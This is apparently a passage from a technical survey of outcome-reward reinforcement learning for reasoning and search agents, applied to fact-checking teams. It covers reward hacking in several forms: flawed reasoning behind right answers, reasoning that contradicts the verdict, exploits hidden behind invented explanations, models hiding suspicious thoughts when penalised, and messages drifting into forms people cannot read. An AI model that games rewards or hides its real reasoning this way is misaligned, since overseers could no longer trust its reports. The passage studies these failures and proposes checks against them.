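A reader could repair many of the missing preconditions by adding a line, but a miracle step has no reasoning to repair. On problems with miracle steps, the right answer was among the model's 64 most likely direct replies 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the other types. This fits the idea that the model could already produce an answer directly and switched to it when its derivation failed.

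Repeated attempts make these faults easier to overlook. With 1,024 attempts per AIME 2024 problem, the same model found the right answer to about 58% of the problems but a sound solution to only 26.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the solutions, and its judgments agreed well with those of human experts (an F1 of 0.90).

Frontier models from 2025 made such mistakes too. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems on which all of the small model's right answers had come with flawed solutions. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers came with flawed solutions, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates are probably lower on ordinary problems, which aren't selected for flawed solutions.

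Questions that are too hard for the model are a likely source of the problem. If a model can't solve a question, all its right answers come from luck or faulty reasoning, so GRPO gives positive advantages only to bad rollouts. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) found that unsolvable questions promote right answers with flawed reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that, on questions where training brought little progress, the reasoning behind right answers started out poor and didn't improve.

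Ding and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a flawed positive (a right answer with flawed reasoning), and −1 for a wrong answer. While most attempts fail, the group average is below 0, so a flawed positive still has a positive advantage and helps the model get started. Once most attempts succeed, its advantage becomes negative. The model trained this way was more accurate than one trained with ordinary outcome rewards, and it produced fewer flawed positives.

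### Do outcome rewards favour correct reasoning anyway?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding only correct final answers also encourages correct reasoning. It responds to Yue and others, who compared models before and after reinforcement learning on Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as K grew. Yue and others concluded that training only makes a model's existing lines of reasoning more likely and leaves it with fewer of them.

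Wen and colleagues replied that Pass@K also counts right answers from bad reasoning, which an untrained model will produce if it gets enough attempts. Their own measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the chain of thought (CoT), meaning the written reasoning, is correct as well. If D of G attempts have both correct reasoning and the right answer, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

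Suppose four of eight attempts give the right answer, but only two of those four use sound reasoning. With K = 2, Pass@K is 79% and CoT-Pass@K is 46%. Checking the reasoning matters even more for true/false verdicts, where coin flips would reach a Pass@K of 75% with two attempts and 99.9% with ten.

The researchers compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training with DAPO, using a smaller model to check each piece of reasoning several times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the DAPO-trained model had a higher CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is better evidence because those problems came out after the base model's training data cutoff. The advantage was less clear on two easier test sets, and training did not improve performance on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

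To explain the gains, Wen and colleagues use the same calculation that showed why GRPO favours good search queries on average. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, and c the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for correct reasoning and }\ \frac{-c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for faulty reasoning.}$$

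As long as α is greater than β, training makes correct reasoning more likely. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between them to widen during training, as faulty reasoning leads to the right answer less often.

The trouble is that the theorem treats all faulty reasoning as one kind. Suppose a model uses three approaches equally often:

| Approach | Chance of the right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
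| Correct reasoning | 90% | +0.55 |
| Faulty shortcut that usually works | 90% | +0.55 |
| Careless reasoning | 10% | −1.11 |

Here α is 0.9 and β is 0.5, so the theorem applies, and faulty reasoning has a negative advantage on average. But training encourages the shortcut as strongly as correct reasoning. As the careless approach disappears, β rises towards 0.9 and the pressure to reason correctly fades. Something similar may have happened in Ding and colleagues' training run. If the share of flawed positives holds steady while accuracy rises, faulty reasoning is probably reaching the right answer more often, which is the opposite of what Wen and colleagues expect.

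Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail, and that training could then reinforce faulty reasoning. In their training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly. After 180 updates, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial share of those answers still contained faulty reasoning. Ding and colleagues saw no such rise, but they used a smaller model and a different judge, so the two results don't show whether such a rise is typical.

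*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a very simple model learns to trace a path through a network of points one point at a time, even though the reward depends only on the endpoint. The proof requires enough short paths in the training data, and the task is impossible without intermediate steps. This task suits outcome rewards much better than judging true/false claims, where α − β can't exceed 0.5 if faulty reasoning does no worse than a coin flip.

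Researchers also disagree about what improves inside the model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes which final answers a model gives, but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Such a change could still improve the written solutions, so the finding doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' measurements.

A developer can find flawed positives in a fact-checking team by sampling correct verdicts and having a careful reader or a strong model mark the first invalid step in each, if there is one. The key figure is the share of correct verdicts with sound reasoning, tracked during training and separately for easy and hard claims. A step's high causal importance doesn't show that it is valid, because a false step can be essential to reaching the answer. If a model does the marking, people should check some of its decisions, because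 Ding and colleagues found that many models flagged trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction.

### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

An outcome reward doesn't require a model's reasoning to agree with its answer. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the two agreed in a 7-billion-parameter model that watches videos of everyday activities and chooses the next action from several options. GRPO raised the model's accuracy on the hardest questions, about unfamiliar tasks and places, from 31.3% to 46.7%. Yet GPT-4.1 judged that the model's reasoning supported its answer only 57.9% of the time. In one example, the reasoning suggested moving a ball to a golf tee, but the answer was "hit ball with club".

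The researchers say GRPO often makes reasoning and answers less consistent, but they give no consistency figure for the untrained model. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports a decline under GRPO, also on multiple-choice questions with images or video.

GRPO-CARE gives a bonus to right answers that follow from the reasoning. A slowly updated copy of the model reads the reasoning and calculates how likely the answer is, and rollouts that do well compared with their group earn the bonus. The method also removes the penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers tested that change separately, along with a version that has the copy write a new answer from the reasoning and rewards the rollout if the new answer is right:

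| Training | Accuracy on the hardest questions | Reasoning supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| GRPO-CARE | 53.4% | 82.4% |
| Reward for a right answer rewritten from the reasoning | 49.4% | 86.4% |

Removing the drift penalty alone accounts for 12.1 of GRPO-CARE's 24.5 points of improvement. The researchers suggest that the penalty mostly constrains the reasoning, which is usually much longer than the answer. Training can then change the answer while the reasoning stays close to the untrained model's. A developer who finds many contradictions should check the drift penalty before adding a new reward.

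To detect contradictions between a verdict and its reasoning, a developer can hide the verdict, give the reasoning to another model and ask which verdict the reasoning supports. If the inferred verdicts are much less accurate than the team's actual verdicts, training has improved the verdicts more than the reasoning.

In another test, the developer keeps the reasoning fixed but swaps the options from "A: true, B: false" to "A: false, B: true". A team that still answers "A" is choosing by the option's position rather than by its own conclusion.

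### Drift in language

Outcome rewards don't favour any particular language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only with reinforcement learning, produced hard-to-read reasoning that mixed languages. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. Wen and colleagues instead connect it with faulty logic in the model before reinforcement learning, but a solution that mixes languages can still be valid.

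DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a reward for consistent language during GRPO, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts. According to DeepSeek's paper, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" but made the reasoning more readable. Mixing languages may have helped the model a little, or the extra reward may have weakened the training for accuracy. Either way, someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the less readable version.

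DeepSeek-R1's final training combined rule-based rewards with learned ones, so its readable reasoning is weak evidence of what outcome-only training produces. DeepSeek still listed language mixing as an open problem for queries in languages other than English and Chinese.

When agents train as a team, their messages could drift as well as their thoughts, for example into abbreviations that outsiders can't read. One test is to replace each message with a plain-language paraphrase and rerun the verdict agent. If accuracy drops even though the paraphrase keeps everything a person can find in the message, the original wording probably carried information that people can't see.

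To detect ordinary drift, a program can measure how much of each thought is in an unexpected language, excluding quotations from foreign sources. The developer should compare samples from throughout training, since a gradual change is easy to miss if you look only at the final model.

### Exploits that the reasoning doesn't mention

A search agent might find a published fact-check of the claim it is assessing, copy the rating and write an argument that appears to be its own. If the developers wanted the agent to weigh the evidence itself, this is reward hacking, and it may not be visible in the transcript. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit hacking, which is visible in the model's output, from implicit hacking, in which plausible but invented reasoning hides the exploit.

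Language models gave misleading explanations before outcome-only training became common. Mang and colleagues cite several studies on this, including Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), and note that a model biased towards an answer may invent a plausible justification for it. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that outcome rewards raise accuracy without making the written reasoning faithful.

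*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that outcome rewards may encourage the shortcuts some models take on difficult science questions. When a model can't derive an answer, guessing one and checking whether it fits earns more reward than giving up, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model derived it or found it this way. Confirming the conjecture would require training models with different rewards and comparing them.

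Some results for frontier models are encouraging. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured two properties of written reasoning in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow it, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model scored both, and several frontier models did well on difficult tests.

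But an invented argument can be clear and complete, so it could score highly on both measures while hiding the real reason for the answer. Emmons and colleagues therefore recommend their method to supplement, not replace, tests with deliberately evasive models. It also matters whether a model needs to write its reasoning down or merely tends to, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that existing tests often don't separate the two. A model that can exploit a flaw without writing about it may stop mentioning it after a small change in training. Penalising suspicious thoughts can make this worse by teaching a model to hide them while continuing the behaviour.

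A developer can test whether the team uses exploits without mentioning them by planting one. For example, they could add a line to the page data that gives a verdict for each claim, then reverse the planted verdicts and rerun the team. Suppose 60 of the team's 200 verdicts change, compared with 12 when the developer reruns it without an edit. The planted line then accounts for roughly 48 changes. If only 10 of the 60 changed rollouts mention the line, someone reading the transcripts would miss most of its influence.

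This works only for exploits the developer thinks of. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* proposes a more general approach, measuring how much reasoning the model needs. An exploit often takes less effort than a real solution, so a model that already gives the rewarded answer when its reasoning is cut very short is worth investigating. Easy claims and remembered answers produce the same pattern, so an early answer doesn't prove that the model is cheating.

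### Which check finds which failure

| Failure | Effect on the verdict score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the common label | Raises it if the test set has a similar mix of labels | Accuracy for each label, compared with always giving the commonest answer |
| Remembering the answer | Raises it on familiar claims | Verdicts without searching, and claims about recent events |
| Answering without evidence | Raises it if wrong answers cost no more than refusals | Delete the evidence and compare how often the team declines |
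| Trusting repetition or source labels | Often none on clean test data | Add copies of a false claim, or swap the labels |
| Faulty reasoning | None when the verdict is right | Share of right verdicts with sound reasoning |
| Reasoning that contradicts the verdict | None when the verdict is right | Hide the verdict and infer it from the reasoning |
| Drift in language | None, or a slight gain | Track language during training and paraphrase messages |
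| Unmentioned reward hacking | Raises it while the exploit works | Plant a clue, reverse it and count how often the reasoning mentions it |

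## Adding rewards for intermediate steps

When an audit finds that a team searches badly or ignores its evidence, the developers can reward the steps as well as the verdict. They then need a way to recognise a good step, such as a list of facts to find or a judge that reads the team's thoughts. The model may also learn to hack the new reward. Matching experts' annotations, as ProFact does, takes a lot of human work. The methods below take less, and some need no human labels for steps. Researchers tested them on open models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but not on fact checking.

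### Rewarding searches that find the answer

DeSA, the two-stage method from Wang and colleagues, needs only reference answers. In the first stage, a rollout earns 1 if the retrieved text contains a reference answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent answers. In the second stage, it earns 1 for an exact match. The researchers used GRPO and the same training questions as Search-R1. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter agent, pooled over seven test collections:

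| Training | Deficient rollouts | Retrieval recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 23.36% | 59.50% | 36.0% |
| DeSA, after the first stage | 14.60% | 62.55% | 29.2% |
| DeSA, after both stages | 6.96% | 64.50% | 40.3% |

Nearly half of the drop in deficient rollouts came in the second stage, which rewarded only the answer. Outcome rewards can therefore improve how an agent searches, at least if it has already learned to search well.

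Average exact match over the seven collections rose from 33.6% to 36.3% for the smaller agent and from 39.6% to 41.8% for one with 7 billion parameters. About 60% of the smaller agent's gain came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. The smaller agent scored 35.0% when trained in a single stage on an equal mixture of the two rewards. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stages need to be separate, but a difference of 1.3 points could easily be chance, since changing only the random seed moved exact match by as much as 5 points in the earlier comparison of small search agents.

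The first stage can also go on too long. After about 50 updates, recall kept rising but exact match dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues say the agent had begun to exploit the recall reward at the expense of its answers. It may instead have lost the ability to answer, since nothing in that stage rewarded answering. Agents that started the second stage after the drop needed much more training to recover, so the researchers recommend switching just before exact match falls.

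DeSA's recall reward works best when answers are distinctive, such as names. The word "false" could appear on almost any page, so a fact-checking team would need to choose a key detail for each claim and look for that in the pages instead. For the Eiffel Tower claim, that detail might be "Chrysler Building", although a page can mention the building without giving its height or date.

DeSA's better searching did not lead to better use of the evidence. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, the larger DeSA agent's thoughts used the retrieved evidence 25.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 16.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 68.5% and 56.4% for Search-R1. The audited Search-R1 agent was trained with PPO from a base model, while DeSA was trained with GRPO from an instruction-tuned one. Those differences probably don't explain the gap, because a ReSearch agent that also used GRPO and an instruction-tuned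 model scored 69.2% and 56.7%. The audit didn't include an agent trained like DeSA but rewarded only for exact match, so it can't show whether the recall reward made DeSA's thoughts use the evidence less.

### Rewarding thoughts that use the evidence

VERITAS, Zhou and colleagues' training method, adds two of their audit measures to the reward:

$$R=r_{\text{exact match}}+0.05\,r_{\text{evidence}}+0.02\,r_{\text{answer}}$$

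The evidence reward depends on how well the agent's thoughts use what it has just retrieved. The answer reward checks whether the last thought contains the final answer. The researchers left out the link from thoughts to queries because the agents already did well on it.

The smaller judge from the audit supplied the evidence reward, because having Claude judge every thought would have been too slow and expensive. The smaller judge is an open 14-billion-parameter model trained on 24,000 labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It agreed with Claude on 90% of another 3,000 examples.

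They also trained the agent on the exact-match reward alone for one full pass through the data, then gradually raised the weights on the new rewards over the next half pass. The rest of the setup followed Search-R1, with PPO and a 7-billion-parameter base model.

| Training | Evidence use | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.608 | 43.1% |
| With evidence reward, delayed | 0.697 | 44.7% |
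| With answer reward, delayed | 0.652 | 43.9% |
| With both rewards, delayed | 0.693 | 44.5% |
| With evidence reward from the start | 0.766 | 43.3% |

The evidence reward produced most of the improvement. It even raised the link between the last thought and the answer from 0.808 to 0.869, about as much as rewarding that link directly (0.865). Three more runs with the delayed evidence reward reached 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5% exact match, so the result is repeatable, though the baseline is a single agent.

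Zhou and colleagues' results on individual datasets only weakly support their claim that more faithful reasoning led to more accurate answers. Evidence use rose most on Natural Questions, from 0.762 to 0.933, but exact match rose by only 0.4 points, the smallest gain among the seven datasets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, evidence use barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.354, yet exact match rose by 4.2 points, the largest gain. The new reward may have helped accuracy in some other way, for instance by changing how the agent searched.

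The last row of the table is also open to interpretation. Zhou and colleagues think that rewarding evidence use from the start made the agent hack the reward, because it had less chance to explore different ways of reasoning. But this agent was as accurate as the baseline and scored 16 points higher on evidence use, which is an improvement if the scores are real. The scores may be inflated, because the same judge also supplied the reward. Having Claude or human readers score a sample from both agents would help show whether they are.

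An agent could fool this judge by restating each passage without drawing any conclusion from it. The answer reward is easier to exploit, because an agent can list every candidate answer in its last thought, which will then contain the right one.

### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* trains Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on the outcome reward plus one of its two audit measures, causal importance or sufficiency. To save time, it measures causal importance at every tenth of the reasoning instead of after every token.

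Each reward raised the measure it targeted and generally raised the other reward's measure too. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Reasoning that had consisted of vague plans now included more of the intermediate steps. On tasks where the model was almost always wrong, the new rewards did not reliably make it more accurate, because they contain no information about how to solve the task.

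A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, since the verifier would then have the question in both conditions. The researchers therefore built a stricter test that also deletes paraphrases of the question. The trained models still improved on this test, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain.

Self-contained reasoning that leads to a wrong answer also earns the sufficiency reward. The researchers got the best results when they weighted sufficiency and outcome equally, but a wrong answer with self-contained reasoning then earns as much as a right answer with useless reasoning. Giving the sufficiency reward only to right answers would remove this problem.

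Reasoning scores higher on causal importance when the decisive step comes late, so a model can raise its score by writing filler first. A developer who rewards causal importance should therefore track where in the reasoning the answer is settled.

### Imitating worked examples first

The same researchers found that a few good examples of reasoning could improve both measures without any new reward. They chose eight puzzle tasks on which causal importance and sufficiency had ended near zero, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write reasoning for them as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate this reasoning, but not the final answers, and then trained it with GRPO on outcomes alone.

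| Worked examples | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Both measures kept rising during the outcome-only stage, which suggests that once the model had a useful way of reasoning, the outcome reward strengthened it. Two examples can hardly teach a model to solve a new kind of puzzle, so it had probably struggled partly because it wasn't in the habit of writing out its steps.

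These were computer-generated puzzles, and the examples came from a much stronger model. A fact-checking team would need examples of good questions, searches and reports as well as good reasoning.

### Crediting the search that found the evidence

If a reward for good steps is added to the rollout's total reward, ordinary GRPO spreads it over every step, including the bad ones, as happened in ProFact. Two recent methods instead give each search its own advantage.

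Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STAMP*, trace the sources cited in an agent's final answer back to the searches that found them. Each training question comes with an evidence graph, which lists the people, places or things the agent must discover and the facts that connect them. After a rollout, GPT-5.1 checks which items the cited documents support. Each supported item is worth 0.03, shared among its supporting documents. The credit for a document goes to the step that first brought it up, with a limit of 0.10 per step. A step with credit c then has the advantage

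$$A'=A\,\big(1+\operatorname{sign}(A)\,c\big)$$

Training reinforces a useful search up to 10% more if the rollout succeeds and penalises it up to 10% less if the rollout fails.

*KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) lists the facts needed to answer each question. After every search, DeepSeek-V3.2 marks which of them the agent has found. The method rewards each step for the number of new facts it finds, then calculates a step advantage by comparing it with other steps that began with the same known facts. (The printed formula groups steps by the facts known afterwards, which contradicts the text and would defeat the purpose of the comparison.) The final advantage is 70% ordinary GRPO advantage and 30% step advantage.

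In the earlier example, a team attempted the Eiffel Tower claim four times, and GRPO taught the search agent almost nothing. Suppose that the page about the Chrysler Building supports two items in STAMP's graph and one fact on KnowGPO's list. The search step's advantages are then:

| What the search agent found | Verdict | GRPO | STAMP | KnowGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Chrysler Building | Right | +1 | +1.06 | +1 |
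| Ticket prices | Right | +1 | +1 | +0.4 |
| The Chrysler Building, which the verdict agent overlooked | Wrong | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Ticket prices | Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The good query's average advantage is 0 with GRPO, +0.03 with STAMP and +0.3 with KnowGPO. STAMP doesn't help in the third row because an answer is unlikely to cite a page that the verdict agent overlooked. If the agent had cited the page but misread it, the advantage would be −0.94. When all four verdicts agree, KnowGPO can still teach the search agent, but STAMP can't because it only rescales an advantage that is already zero.

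Xu and colleagues tested STAMP on a 30-billion-parameter model that uses 3 billion of its parameters at a time. They compared it with GRPO on three collections of difficult web-search questions. Accuracy rose from 18.9% with GRPO to 20.9% with STAMP on BrowseComp, from 30.8% to 36.3% on its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and from 70.0% to 73.0% on xbench-DS. The xbench-DS gain amounts to three questions out of 100.

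Poorly assigned step credit gave worse results than no step credit. When STAMP assigned credit by matching names and keywords instead of using GPT-5.1, its accuracy fell to 15.6%, 26.6% and 65.0%, below GRPO's on all three tests. Removing the limit on a step's credit also lowered STAMP's accuracy below GRPO's, perhaps because a single broad query can turn up many relevant pages by luck.

But some of these differences are probably noise. With 0.01 of credit per item instead of 0.03, STAMP again scored below GRPO on all three tests. This is odd, because less credit makes STAMP more like GRPO, and with no credit the two are identical. Halving the limit per step changed each advantage by at most 5%, yet accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. Either training is extremely sensitive to small changes, or the results vary a lot from run to run.

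KnowGPO's results raise the same doubt. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues report the following accuracy:

| Training | Xbench-2505 | Xbench-2510 | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.0% | 34.0% | 32.9% | 35.0% |
| KnowGPO with no weight on steps | 45.0% | 28.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| KnowGPO with 30% weight on steps | 48.0% | 36.0% | 38.8% | 40.2% |
| KnowGPO with 50% weight on steps | 47.0% | 35.0% | 36.3% | 37.9% |

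The first two rows describe the same method according to the paper's formula, but their scores differ by up to 6 points. The 2-point gains on the Xbench tests are therefore weak evidence. The gains of 5.9 and 5.2 points on the other two tests are stronger evidence, though both are slightly smaller than the largest difference between those two rows.

Agents could exploit both methods with very broad queries that return many facts at once. STAMP also gives them a reason to cite more pages, although GPT-5.1 checks at most 15 per rollout. Neither method gives credit for repeating a successful search.

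### Rewarding the planner and the answerer separately

In a team, developers can also give each role its own reward. *DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) does this for a system that writes long research reports. A planner draws up a graph of searches, with intermediate reports that combine their results, and revises the graph after seeing what the searches found. An answerer then writes the intermediate and final reports. Both roles use the same 8-billion-parameter model, each with its own small set of added weights.

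The planner trains first, and its reward doesn't depend on the final report. An invalid plan gets no reward, while a valid one gets up to 0.4 for covering a list of topics the report should include, 0.3 for relevant and varied queries, and 0.3 for a graph that draws on several branches and reuses evidence between them. The answerer then trains on fixed plans. Half its reward depends on whether the intermediate reports cover the points in the plan. The other half depends on a language model's assessment of the final report and on how many words the final report reuses from the intermediate reports.

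Hussain and colleagues compared training the two roles separately with training both at once on a single reward for the final report. Separate training scored 3.7 to 4.7 points higher on three benchmarks. The two methods differ in both the rewards and the order of training, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

They then gave plans from different planners to the same outside model, GPT-4.1, and scored its reports:

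| Source of the plan | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner before reinforcement learning | 35.4 | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Trained on the final report | 37.5 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Trained on its own reward | 39.8 | 39.7 | 69.4 |

This is good evidence that rewarding the planner directly produced better plans. It also suggests that rewarding only the final report improved the plans about a third to a half as much.

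However, the results depend on the combination of rewards. Without the reward for covering the planned points, the complete system scored lower on all three benchmarks than it had before any reinforcement learning. Removing the reward for reusing the intermediate reports lowered the scores by only 0.7 to 1.3 points, but the share of their wording that appeared in the final report fell from 0.82 to 0.61. The answerer had begun to bypass its own intermediate reports, much as ReMA's planner learned to do without its reasoner.

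Several parts of the reward measure wording instead of substance. A plan can earn credit for phrases that resemble the required topics, even if it would miss important content. The answerer's reports also grew longer during training. Two of the measures can indirectly reward length because they count how many expected words appear in the text, and adding text never lowers that count. Hussain and colleagues don't consider the longer reports reward hacking because nothing in the reward refers to length. The system also doesn't check whether its sources support what it writes.

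### Using a learned step scorer

If developers have no list of facts or topics, they can use a process reward model to score each step. The simplest way to combine one with GRPO is to use the product of a rollout's step scores as its reward. *VeriGate* tested this on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter scorer. A 1.5-billion-parameter solver trained this way scored 31.2% on GSM8K and 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 71.1% and 39.8% after ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter solver did almost as well as it did with ordinary GRPO.

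On a set of hard problems, the scorer's ratings rose quickly while the share of correct answers barely changed. The training scorer gave the solutions an average of 0.51, but a second scorer that wasn't used in training gave them 0.03, which suggests reward hacking. Some solutions had numbered steps and a tidy format but reached a wrong answer.

VeriGate's own method uses the scorer only when every attempt at a problem fails, because the model then can't learn from outcome rewards. In each such group of attempts, a step's value is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. The method subtracts the group's average value and divides by the standard deviation, so steps in the same attempt can have different advantages. With this method, the training scorer gave an average of 0.20 and the second scorer 0.14, a much smaller gap.

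The paper reports average relative gains in accuracy of about 20% for the smaller solver and 12% for the larger. Relative gains look large when the starting score is low. In percentage points, average accuracy rose by about 3.0 and 1.6. On MATH-500, the smaller solver reached 41.6%, while the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO reached 44.4% without a step scorer.

The condition that every attempt must fail seems to matter most. Adding it to the method that multiplies the scores brought accuracy on GSM8K back up from 31.2% to 71.0%, while removing it from VeriGate lowered accuracy there from 72.1% to 67.7%.

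The paper also proves that an exploit provides no benefit if it shifts or rescales the values of all steps in the group in the same way, because the averaging cancels it out. But a new exploit appears in only some of the rollouts at first, and those rollouts then have higher advantages than the others, so the exploit can spread. Adding up later scores may also reward length. If scores run from 0 to 1, the first step of a solution with ten mediocre steps at 0.5 has a value of 5, compared with 3.6 for a solution with four good steps at 0.9.

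VeriGate would rarely use its scorer on true/false claims, because if each verdict has an even chance of being right, all eight attempts at a claim will fail only 0.4% of the time. It also deliberately skips groups in which every attempt is right, even if the reasoning is poor. A fact-checking team that wanted to fix such reasoning would have to score the steps in those groups too. It would also need a scorer that can tell whether evidence supports a step, since these scorers were built for mathematics.

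### Choosing a reward

| Reward | What it needs | What earns credit | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall (DeSA) | Distinctive reference answers | Retrieving text that contains the answer | Searching well but no longer answering |
| Use of evidence (VERITAS) | A judge of thoughts | Responding to retrieved evidence | Restating passages without reasoning |
| Causal importance | The model's own probabilities | Reasoning that changes the answer | Writing filler before the decisive step |
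| Sufficiency | A strong outside model | Reasoning that stands on its own | Copying the question |
| Source of evidence (STAMP) | Evidence graphs, citations and a strong judge | Finding a source that the answer cites | Broad queries and extra citations |
| New facts (KnowGPO) | A list of facts per question and a judge | Finding facts not yet known | Broad queries |
| Separate roles (DecomposeR) | A list of topics per question and a judge | Good plans and reports that follow them | Matching the expected wording, or writing more |
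| Learned step scorer | A scorer suited to the task | Steps that the scorer rates highly | Copying the style that the scorer prefers |

Worked examples are a sensible first step because a few dozen may be enough and they need no judge during training. If the searches are still poor, the best choice depends on the annotations available. A team with lists of key facts can credit individual searches, as KnowGPO does. AVeriTeC's annotated questions could supply such a list. A judge would check whether the retrieved pages answer each question, which avoids ProFact's reliance on similar wording. A developer with only true/false labels can't use DeSA's recall reward. In that case, judging the use of evidence is more practical than measuring causal importance or sufficiency, which both work poorly with two-way verdicts.

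A judge's random mistakes are less dangerous than its consistent ones. If a judge passes 90% of good thoughts and 10% of bad ones, training still favours good thoughts but needs more rollouts. But if the judge passes 95% of bad thoughts that contain a stock phrase, the model gets more reward for using the phrase than for reasoning well. Testing the judge on ordinary rollouts may not reveal this, because training has not yet rewarded the model for using such phrases. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 91% agreement with a human annotator has this limitation, since it comes from Search-R1 rollouts. Developers should test the judge again on rollouts from the newly trained model. They should also keep a second judge out of training and stop training if the two judges' scores begin to diverge.

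Giving the step scores a small weight limits the damage a poor judge can do, but not always with GRPO. When every verdict in a group is right, the step scores determine the whole update however small their weight, as in ProFact. Zhou and colleagues used PPO, so they didn't face this problem. With GRPO, it is safer to calculate the step advantage separately and then give it a fixed weight, as KnowGPO does.

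Rewarding intermediate steps can add little time to each training update. In KnowGPO, judging the searches took 356 seconds per update, compared with 2,574 seconds for generating the rollouts, and most of the judging could run at the same time as the next batch. Preparing the data may take more computation, since KnowGPO needs at least one successful rollout for each question to build its list of facts. Sufficiency needs no such preparation, but it requires two answers from an outside model for every rollout.

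## Comparing reward schemes under equal conditions

Papers that propose a step reward usually report that it beats outcome-only training, but the two systems they compare often differ in more than the reward. The system with the step reward may also search a more complete collection of documents, learn from more questions, train for longer or have better-tuned settings, and any of these can raise its score.

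Some papers control for some of the differences between training setups. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) gives its outcome-only baseline the same model, training data and context length as its own method. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compares 100 training steps of its method, SSPO, with 200 steps of GRPO, and SSPO still performs better. However, the paper copies other agents' scores from their own papers, so those comparisons also reflect different search tools and training data.

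| Hold fixed | What could otherwise explain a win |
|---|---|
| Starting model, instructions and tool format | A model that already knows how to call the search engine |
| Documents and search engine | More questions with findable answers |
| Training questions and annotations | More data, or extra information about good steps |
| Training algorithm, apart from the reward | A switch from PPO to GRPO, for example |
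| Rollouts, searches and generated text | More attempts to learn from |
| Tuning effort and choice of final version | A better learning rate, or stopping at a lucky moment |
| Test questions and scoring | An easier test |

### Four ways to credit one rollout

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods under the same GRPO objective. Search-R1 uses a plain outcome reward, while GiGPO, Tree-GRPO and IGPO assign different credit to different steps without using human labels for each step.

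Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) designed GiGPO, presented in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, for tasks where an agent keeps returning to the same place, such as a room or a shopping page. GiGPO gathers all the actions that a group of rollouts took from the same state and compares what followed. It discounts the final reward for each step between the action and the reward, so quick successes count for more. It then adds the resulting step advantage to the ordinary one. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where most states recur, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 90.8% of the time with GiGPO and 77.6% with GRPO, averaged over three seeds. If no state recurs, GiGPO is the same as GRPO. Search agents rarely see exactly the same text twice, so Zhao and colleagues matched states by similarity.

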